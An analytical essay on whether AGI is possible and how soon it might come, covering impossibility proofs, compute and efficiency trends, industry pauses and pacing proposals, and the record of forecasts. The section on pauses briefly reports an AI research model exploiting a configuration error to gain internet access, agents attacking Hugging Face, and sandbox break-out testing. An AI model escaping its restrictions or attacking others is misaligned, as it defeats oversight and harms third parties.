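Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 2. The puzzle's examples don't have to resemble human behaviour, so a method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on them. The proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method must learn from *any* data a computer can efficiently generate, including the output of cryptographic functions. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this requirement is too strong. Human behaviour has far more structure than arbitrary data. For example, a record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess, which eliminates most of the patterns a learner would otherwise have to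 consider.

Guerzhoy applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data coming from human behaviour, so the same steps would "prove" that no machine can learn to classify these photographs, though neural networks have done so since 2012. They would even "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

A defender could answer that some human behaviour is this hard to learn. A person can encrypt a message by hand, and nobody could learn to predict the result without the secret key. Guerzhoy replies that failing at such a task is weak evidence about intelligence. The problem may become much easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps, and without those steps or the key, another person couldn't solve it either.

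Children also pose a difficulty for the theorem's conclusion, because they learn human behaviour from examples of it in a few years, with far less data than Dr. Ingenia has. Presumably they can do this because they start with useful inductive biases, tendencies to try some patterns before others. Guerzhoy thinks any successful proof would have to show that no machine could have suitable biases. Hall (2007) describes an older argument in *Self-improving AI* that a learner needs strong biases to learn quickly, but strong biases limit what it can learn, so no practical learner can be fully general. This doesn't rule out a machine with suitable biases either, because people are practical learners too, and a machine with limits like theirs would still count as AGI.

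Language models already seem to do what the theorem is supposed to rule out. They predict the next word a person wrote much better than chance, and this is a way of predicting human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may succeed when n is very small, but a page of ordinary text takes more than 20,000 bits to store. The theorem still holds, since it concerns the hardest data a learner might face, but it does not show that the data people actually produce are as hard to learn from.

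The theorem is also about resemblance to people, which is different from ability. The best chess programs beat every human player, but they would be poor imitations of one because they often play moves that no grandmaster would consider. The difference matters in psychology, where some researchers want to use AI systems in place of human volunteers. In Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*, van Rooij warns colleagues that they can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code". That is sensible advice whether or not the theorem applies, because a machine could do all of a person's intellectual work and still be a poor guide to how people think.

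Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour in a feasible time. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable.

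## The argument from material progress

If neither logic nor physics rules out AGI, people might get there simply by continuing to improve their machines. The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a TED talk from June 2016, said that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming must find a fault in one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
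2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Human intelligence is probably nowhere near the highest possible.

Harris argues that if all three assumptions are true, machines will eventually pass human ability unless something interrupts the work. He supports the first by pointing out that the brain is made of atoms and can think. For the second, he says that people badly want to cure Alzheimer's disease and understand economies, and need more intelligence to do it.

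He bases the third assumption partly on speed. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so he thinks a machine no smarter than a team of Stanford researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week. This compares single components, and a machine that needed a million electronic steps to match one step in a brain would be no faster than the brain. But the assumption doesn't depend on a speedup that large. The human brain had to evolve to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, and it would be odd if the best design within those limits were also the best without them.

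### Is any progress enough?

Harris also says that the rate of improvement doesn't matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone." This is false if the gains shrink quickly. Suppose human ability is 1 and machines start at 0. If they gain 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, their total after n steps is 1 − 1/2^n. They reach about 0.999 after ten steps and keep improving forever, but never reach 1.

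Some shrinking gains add up without limit. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on pass 1 at the third step and eventually pass any number, though they take about 33,600 steps to pass 10. Even gains with a limit can pass human ability if the limit is high enough. If human ability were 0.9, machines that gained 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 would pass it at the fourth step. So Harris needs evidence that returns don't fall off too soon, and the existence of brains doesn't provide it.

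Steady progress might also fail to produce general intelligence if it is very slow. If machines closed a thousandth of the original gap each year, they would need 1,000 years to close it. With a 0.1% chance each year that something ended AI research for good, the chance of research lasting that long would be about 37%.

### How fast the inputs are growing

AI has been growing quickly. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Epoch also combines many test results into a single capabilities index, and the top score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared.

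Clusters of chips have grown too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at one site for Astra. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped TPUs (the AI chips it makes with Google) with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, double the previous quarter's total.

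The world's capacity for running agents has grown faster still, increasing 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on Epoch's estimate, explains that the figure measures how many agent requests the chips could serve at once, which depends heavily on memory. Much of the gain came from one generation of Nvidia chips. Epoch estimates that the GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, but that its successor has only 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, so it expects growth to slow. The estimate is also theoretical, and in a test with the Kimi K3 model the GB300 produced about half the predicted output.

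Developers also need less computation each year to get the same result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared over 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

All this is expensive. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year. Investors are still willing to pay, and in November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. But nobody can keep up this rate of growth for long, since five more years of it would bring the four companies' spending to $12.6 trillion, over a tenth of what the world now produces in a year.

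### Are the returns shrinking?

By one measure, the returns to scaling do shrink in the way that would undermine Harris's claim. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the penalty for wrong predictions. Part of the penalty never goes away, because nobody could predict every word. According to their formula, the rest falls by about 30% with each tenfold increase in computation, if developers divide the computation well between a larger model and more data. About 70% of it remains after one tenfold increase, 49% after two and 34% after three. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before and reduces the penalty by less.

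A model's abilities need not level off as the penalty nears its floor, because the last small improvements in prediction may be the ones that require it to follow a proof or understand a plot. The capabilities index has kept rising steadily, but its points have no natural size, so nobody can say whether a 14-point gain now represents as much progress as a 14-point gain did two years ago.

Progress in computer chips has also required increasing effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of transistors on a chip with the amount of research that chip companies paid for. The number of transistors had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the time of the study each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had then.

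On these figures, each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, ten doublings would have taken about 39 years instead of 20, and twenty doublings about 190 years instead of 40. Progress would have slowed but never stopped, which supports Harris's claim that machines will keep improving. It does not support his remark that the rate is unimportant, since a delay of 150 years matters to almost everyone who asks about AGI.

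AI might supply some of the extra research effort itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data this autumn. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI. The uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but also that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to this argument.

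### Power, chips and data

The computation used in training runs can't keep growing twice as fast as the supply of chips. If the largest run used 5% of the world's AI computing power today, at that rate the largest run in four years would need 80%, unless it took longer. OpenAI already faced this problem in 2025. Each big GPT model had used roughly 100 times the computation of the last, and Transformer reports that another such increase would have required about half of the company's chips for three months. GPT-5 instead used less computation for pre-training than GPT-4.5 had. The supply of chips wasn't the only reason, because OpenAI had also found ways to improve a model with less computation.

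*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how large a training run could be at the end of the decade. The last column of the table shows how soon fivefold growth would reach each limit, starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest run in 2025.

| What limits a training run in 2030 | Largest feasible run, in FLOP | Years of fivefold growth after 2025 |
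|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 | 3.7 |
| Supply of chips, including their memory | 9 × 10^29 | 4.7 |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 | 5.2 |
| Time for signals to pass through the model | 3 × 10^31 | 6.8 |

These are middle estimates with wide ranges, but a shortage of power seems likely to end the fivefold trend before 2030, because companies can buy chips faster than they can get power stations and transmission lines. Memory is a bottleneck because only three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips use, and a new factory takes years to build.

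The limit on data is less severe than it first appears. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and developers get the best results by increasing both together, so 20 times the data suits a model with 20 times the parameters, which takes 400 times the computation to train. Developers can also reuse text, add images and video, or let models practise on problems whose answers software can check.

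Better methods could contribute more than extra hardware. If efficiency improved 2.8-fold a year from 2020 to 2030, a 2030 run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would match a run of about 7 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods. That would be enough to meet three of Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI, to which she gave a combined probability of 35%.

But gains in efficiency may depend on growth in computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations separately on small models and could explain only a small part of the gain that Ho and colleagues had measured. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the model. If models stopped growing, improvements in efficiency might slow down.

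### Technologies that stalled

Harris's argument, applied to passenger flight in 1976, would have wrongly predicted faster airliners. Concorde could then cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, at twice the speed of sound. Speed is a matter of physics, people value it, and much higher speeds were possible. But airlines retired Concorde in 2003 without a successor, and airliners now cruise at about the speed they did in the 1960s.

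Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, which ruled out many profitable routes. Most passengers preferred a cheap ticket to a short flight. Engineers could have kept building faster airliners, but too few people would pay for them.

AI could stall in the same way if a much more expensive model were only slightly more useful than a cheap one. GPT-4.5 briefly looked like such a case. Transformer quotes an Epoch analyst who believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic one. But OpenAI improved its models further by training them with rewards, whereas Concorde's makers had no comparable way to avoid the cost of pushing an aircraft through the air. An employer would also have far more uses for a machine that could do any office job than a traveller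 has for three saved hours. AI therefore seems less likely than Concorde to stall for lack of customers, as long as developers keep finding new methods when old ones become too expensive.

### Is it inevitable?

Harris could think only of catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact, that would permanently stop people from improving their machines. He said of AI that "there's no brake to pull." But societies do reject or restrict technologies. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, and Germany closed its last working nuclear power stations in 2023. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists agreed on limits for experiments combining DNA from different organisms. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a success but warns that commercial rivals are much worse at restraint than scientific ones. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations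 of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

AI companies are in a similar position. Two companies may prefer a slow race to a fast one, but each fears that slowing down alone would let the other gain. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally," according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

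Gao was commenting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed by July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to use those tools yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* adds that the signatories disagree with each other. One from Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than react in a panic.

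In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries and, eventually, agreements with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing doesn't mean halting. Altman agreed. Musk also endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

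Companies have also paused some of their own work this year. The last column of the table shows how much the largest training runs would grow during each pause if they followed the fivefold trend.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Length | Normal growth in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training by reward for models it meant to release | 2 weeks | 6% |
| OpenAI, September | Training by reward and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | 5% |
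| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next model | At least 6 weeks | 20% |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold in August. OpenAI restarted it on the 28th. The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. So companies can pause training, but they have done so to make further training safer rather than to give up on AGI.

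In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's delay at the end of November and said it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its safety work by January. He also proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pre-training starts, and that the company released new models in the same month. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a deal with China.

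Governments have been less willing than the companies to slow down. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins," and a Chinese state newspaper called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. American companies that agreed to slow down could also break antitrust law, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. On 3 December the White House and six companies set dates for hiring outside auditors and adopting internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These safety measures don't limit how fast anyone may improve a model.

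The fear of losing to China may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. This makes a temporary American slowdown more practical than Trump suggests, but it doesn't show that China would stop.

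A permanent refusal to build AGI would be much harder, because everyone able to build it would have to take part, and better methods would keep increasing the number who could. If a training run costs $1 billion today and efficiency keeps improving 2.8-fold a year, the same result would cost about $30,000 in ten years, even if chips got no cheaper. A ban on research would slow those improvements, but only if it came before most of them had been made.

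In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because laws affect which uses of a technology make money. According to Common Dreams, even Alexander Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, has urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. A statistician at Berkeley noted that Wang didn't offer to slow Meta down.

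Harris's three assumptions therefore support the conclusion that AGI will come if people can reach it with methods and machines they can afford, and if enough of them keep building. The growth of the past few years is good evidence that progress won't stop immediately, but it can't show that affordable methods will reach human ability. Whether people keep building is partly a political choice, and a six-week delay is too short to change the outcome.

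## How predictions on both sides have fared

People have argued about AGI long enough that some of their predictions can now be checked. Skeptics have usually been wrong about which tests the next models would fail, and optimists have usually expected success in a test or demonstration to change ordinary work sooner than it did.

### Failures that didn't last

Marcus used to test language models with questions that a small child could answer. In one, you put two trophies on a table and add another, and the model has to give the total. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, answered five. Marcus thought such mistakes revealed a lack of understanding that larger models would share.

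In 2022 Marcus argued about this with Scott Alexander, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Alexander expected GPT-4 and GPT-5 to stop making these mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. This autumn, in an open reply to Pinker, Alexander pointed out that GPT-4 could add two and one and that GPT-5 could solve harder problems. Passing Marcus's own questions proves little, because a developer can train a model on a published list of its failures. The models' success on harder questions is better evidence that Alexander was right.

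Alexander also bet a reader in 2022 that within three years an image model could correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. He declared victory after three months but had to take it back when readers objected to the pictures. He won the bet in 2025 with pictures from GPT-4o. The bet shows that people can agree on written terms for a forecast and still disagree about whether the result meets them.

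Pinker's record is harder to grade. Alexander traces Pinker's doubts to 2019. In 2023 Pinker noted that the models of the day couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, adding, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." He didn't say how he would measure improvement. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)* (2023) quotes a safer claim from an interview that year, that we have, and probably always will have, "devices that exceed humans in some challenges and not in others". The part about the present is still true, but the prediction has no date, so it can't be proved wrong soon.

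In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* this September, Pinker (2026) turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, which relays a report by The Decoder, he also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly AI companies would release their products.

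Pinker still rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that people can extrapolate from animals to humans to machines. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replies that models' abilities rise together, so the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests that range from grammar to software engineering. He also recalls a joke paper from 2017 on why machines can never be larger than people. Its argument was that "larger" has no clear meaning because some people are tall and thin and others short and fat, but a cruise ship is larger than a person by any sensible standard.

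This answers the objection that "more intelligent" is meaningless, but it is a weaker guide to the future. Developers have built successive models in much the same way, using more of every input, so scores would tend to rise together whether or not the models have anything like a general ability. The other 20% could also matter a great deal, since one serious weakness can keep a machine from doing a job. Alexander expects continued improvement to raise even the weakest abilities above the human level. That follows only if the gains don't run out first, and Harris's argument has the same gap.

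The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first computer science class. He took this as a sign that AI was a long way from improving itself. He was wrong about code, since agents now write and repair much longer programs. But his main prediction, that AGI is possible and much further away than most pundits say, is still open.

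Marcus did better when he predicted what companies would do with the technology. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which has held up poorly. In March 2024 he forecast that the year would bring seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, price wars, no massive advance, no robust solution to made-up facts and only modest profits. Most of this proved correct. The closest thing to a massive advance was o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it counts.

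Marcus also offered Elon Musk a bet in 2022 that AGI won't exist by the end of 2029. Musk never accepted, but the terms are still a good test because they name five tasks, and Marcus would lose if machines did any three. The tasks include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The proof task looks much easier today than it did in 2022.

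### Tests built to resist scaling

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that scaling alone wouldn't solve them, and ARC Prize has made new versions as the models caught up. These are scores on the two most recent versions:

| Test | Date | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% | A leading model of the time |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% | A leading model of the time |
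| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.16% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management |

A good score on one version of the ARC-AGI benchmark has been a poor guide to the score on the next. Opus 4.6 solved about 69% of the second version, by Anthropic's figures, but scored close to zero on the games in the third, all of which people can solve. If a single general factor explained performance on both versions, we wouldn't expect such a large drop. But the gap closed within six months.

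Astra's two scores come from the same model on the same day, so the difference between them reflects how each harness manages the notes Astra relies on during a long game, not progress. If a harness drops an important discovery halfway through a game, the model has to make it again and scores lower. ARC Prize uses results from the standard harness to compare models because it treats every company's model the same way.

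Mixing the two set-ups can make progress look larger than it was. In a forum thread, intenex complains that ARC Prize's scorecard lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and estimates that Sol would score about 30% with OpenAI's features. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% therefore credits the newer model with gains that came from the better harness. A fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, or about 30% with 99.9%. Both are still very large gains between consecutive models.

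People can argue about which score matters more. An employer who buys Astra also gets OpenAI's memory features, so might reasonably care about the 99.9%. The 62.7% is more relevant to whether the model itself can learn an unfamiliar game, because a general intelligence shouldn't need its maker to organize its notes.

Chollet, the researcher best known for designing tests that language models fail, was reportedly surprised by how quickly one passed. Commenters in the same thread quote him as having expected a frontier model to master the third version in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. After Astra's release, he reportedly wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated and that its speed would surprise a lot of people. These quotations are second-hand and may not be accurate.

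But he had warned in February that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the test directly, as they had the previous one. By his definition, skill gained through a lot of practice is weak evidence of intelligence, and a score doesn't show how many similar games a model practised on. The games also end within a limited number of moves, so they can't test whether a system would remember in March the client preferences it learned in January, which is closer to what Hassabis and Sutton say is missing.

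### Time horizons

METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's data, measures ability in a way that is easier to relate to work. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, not the time the model spends. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish in ten minutes, or fail, on a task that takes a person two hours.

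The horizons have grown very quickly. Most of the figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and its later updates:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
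| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's January figures imply that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March METR corrected its modelling, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in about seven months and a 2,000-hour working year in about two and a half years, or by late summer 2028.

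Nobody knows whether the trend is still on course. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite would take a person eight hours or more. When a model succeeds at almost all the shorter tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few results, and one or two lucky runs can move it by many hours. METR needs longer tasks, but they are expensive because they require paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. The measure that best supported the optimists has therefore stopped working at a time when it would be most useful, because the models have become too capable for its tasks.

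Even a reliable time horizon wouldn't measure everything that matters at work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while a new employee often has to spend much of the first month working out what needs to be done.

### Do mistakes compound?

METR's data also provide a rough test of LeCun's argument that small mistakes will defeat language models on long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a model might have a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person. Its chance of success would then halve with every additional h minutes:

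P = 2^(−t/h)

Setting P to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a little below its later figure. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes. (For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the fit was much better, with a prediction of 19 minutes and an estimate of about 15.)

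The next table compares the constant-failure formula with METR's curve for Opus 4.5, which has a k of about 0.58.

| Time a person needs | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict and better on long ones. If it had kept failing at the rate it did on 27-minute tasks, its 50% horizon would have been only 84 minutes. This seems to weaken the simplest form of LeCun's argument. The results could come from a model that corrects its mistakes, or from one that misinterprets some tasks at the start and does the rest well.

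But the test doesn't isolate the effect of task length, mainly because METR's tasks also differ in other ways. Suppose half of them suit the model, so that its chance of success halves with every 40 hours of task length, while on the other half it halves with every 30 minutes. Mistakes would then compound within each group exactly as LeCun says, but the model's overall success rate would be 76% on 27-minute tasks and 46% on 289-minute tasks, close to what METR found.

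The 80% figure also comes from a fitted curve, which assumes a particular shape and is itself uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. At the bottom of that range, the constant-failure formula would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the fitted 27 minutes. Minutes of human work are also only a stand-in for the number of steps at which a model could go wrong.

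The growth in horizons is a better reply to LeCun than the shape of the curve. His formula makes long tasks hopeless only if the chance of a mistake at each step stays the same. The horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, so if a model's failure rate is constant throughout a task, that rate fell to about a two-hundredth of its earlier level. Still, the gap between the two horizons should worry anyone who wants to rely on a model. An employer who needed work done correctly four times in five could have given Opus 4.5 tasks of only about half an hour, although its headline horizon was almost five hours.

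### What the optimists got wrong

Driverless cars are the clearest case of optimistic predictions that missed their dates. In 2016 Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. By then Waymo had been carrying passengers without a driver for years, so the people who called the technology impossible were wrong too. But Waymo expanded city by city, and most people still drive themselves to work.

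Forecasts about jobs have missed in the same direction. Brooks ridiculed a September 2017 news story that predicted robots would take half of all jobs in 10 to 20 years. The story apparently predicted that the United States would need only 50,000 grounds and maintenance workers instead of a million. Brooks counted no robots doing such work at the time. The 10-year deadline is next September, and the country still employs roughly a million people to look after lawns and gardens.

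In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, predicting that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten years are now up. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That seems fair, but a hospital that followed his advice would now be short of radiologists.

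Optimists also overestimated how much the tools of early 2025 would help programmers. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Economists predicted it would save 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In later work, METR found signs that newer tools do save time, but it had trouble measuring how much, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The study is a reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work, including those of AI company employees.

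The most detailed forecast from the side that expects general AI is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which everyone may die. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, with predictions for each stage of the following years. Early this year, the group graded the first of these predictions and found that progress on the things it could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places in October 2027, two and a half years after publication, would happen about 16 months later, in early 2029. The scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up its own development, so an early delay could grow or shrink.

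With six weeks of 2026 left, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, pointed out that the forecasters had called 2027 their "modal (most likely) year", though he acknowledged that their medians were "somewhat longer". The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 6% in 2030, with the remaining 49% spread over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. The median is 2030, when the total chance that AGI has arrived first passes 50%.

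So a quiet 2027 would be only modest evidence against the forecasters. Pinker also seems to treat 2027 as their date for human extinction, although the passage he quotes from the scenario puts that in mid-2030. The forecasters are partly to blame for the confusion, because they named the scenario after the single most likely year, and most readers took it as the year the forecasters expected.

### What experts expect

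The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked 475 people, most of them AI researchers, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In its March 2025 report, 76% called this unlikely or very unlikely. This is good evidence that LeCun and Marcus aren't isolated, but it isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive, since a researcher who expected one more important idea next year could have given the same answer. It's also unclear whether respondents would count training by reward, which has since produced much of the progress, as scaling or as something new.

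In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked when machines without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that science continued without a major disruption. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast for the same question had been 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it's hard to believe that one year of evidence justified moving the date by thirteen years.

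The group also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. Respondents may have pictured different things, such as a single clever program for one question and a world without jobs for the other. But neither date deserves much confidence when a change of wording moves the answer that far.

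The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a system that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it arrives by then, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. People often quote those years without the condition. A median of 2050 means a 50% chance by that year if AGI arrives before 2100, and multiplying that by 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

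On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the dates are much earlier. In late July the community estimated that the first "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI in October 2032. The weaker system has to pass a kind of Turing test, answer questions that depend on common sense, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger one has to pass a longer and tougher Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The model car task probably explains some of the four-year gap, since robots have improved more slowly than chatbots.

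| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 2116 |
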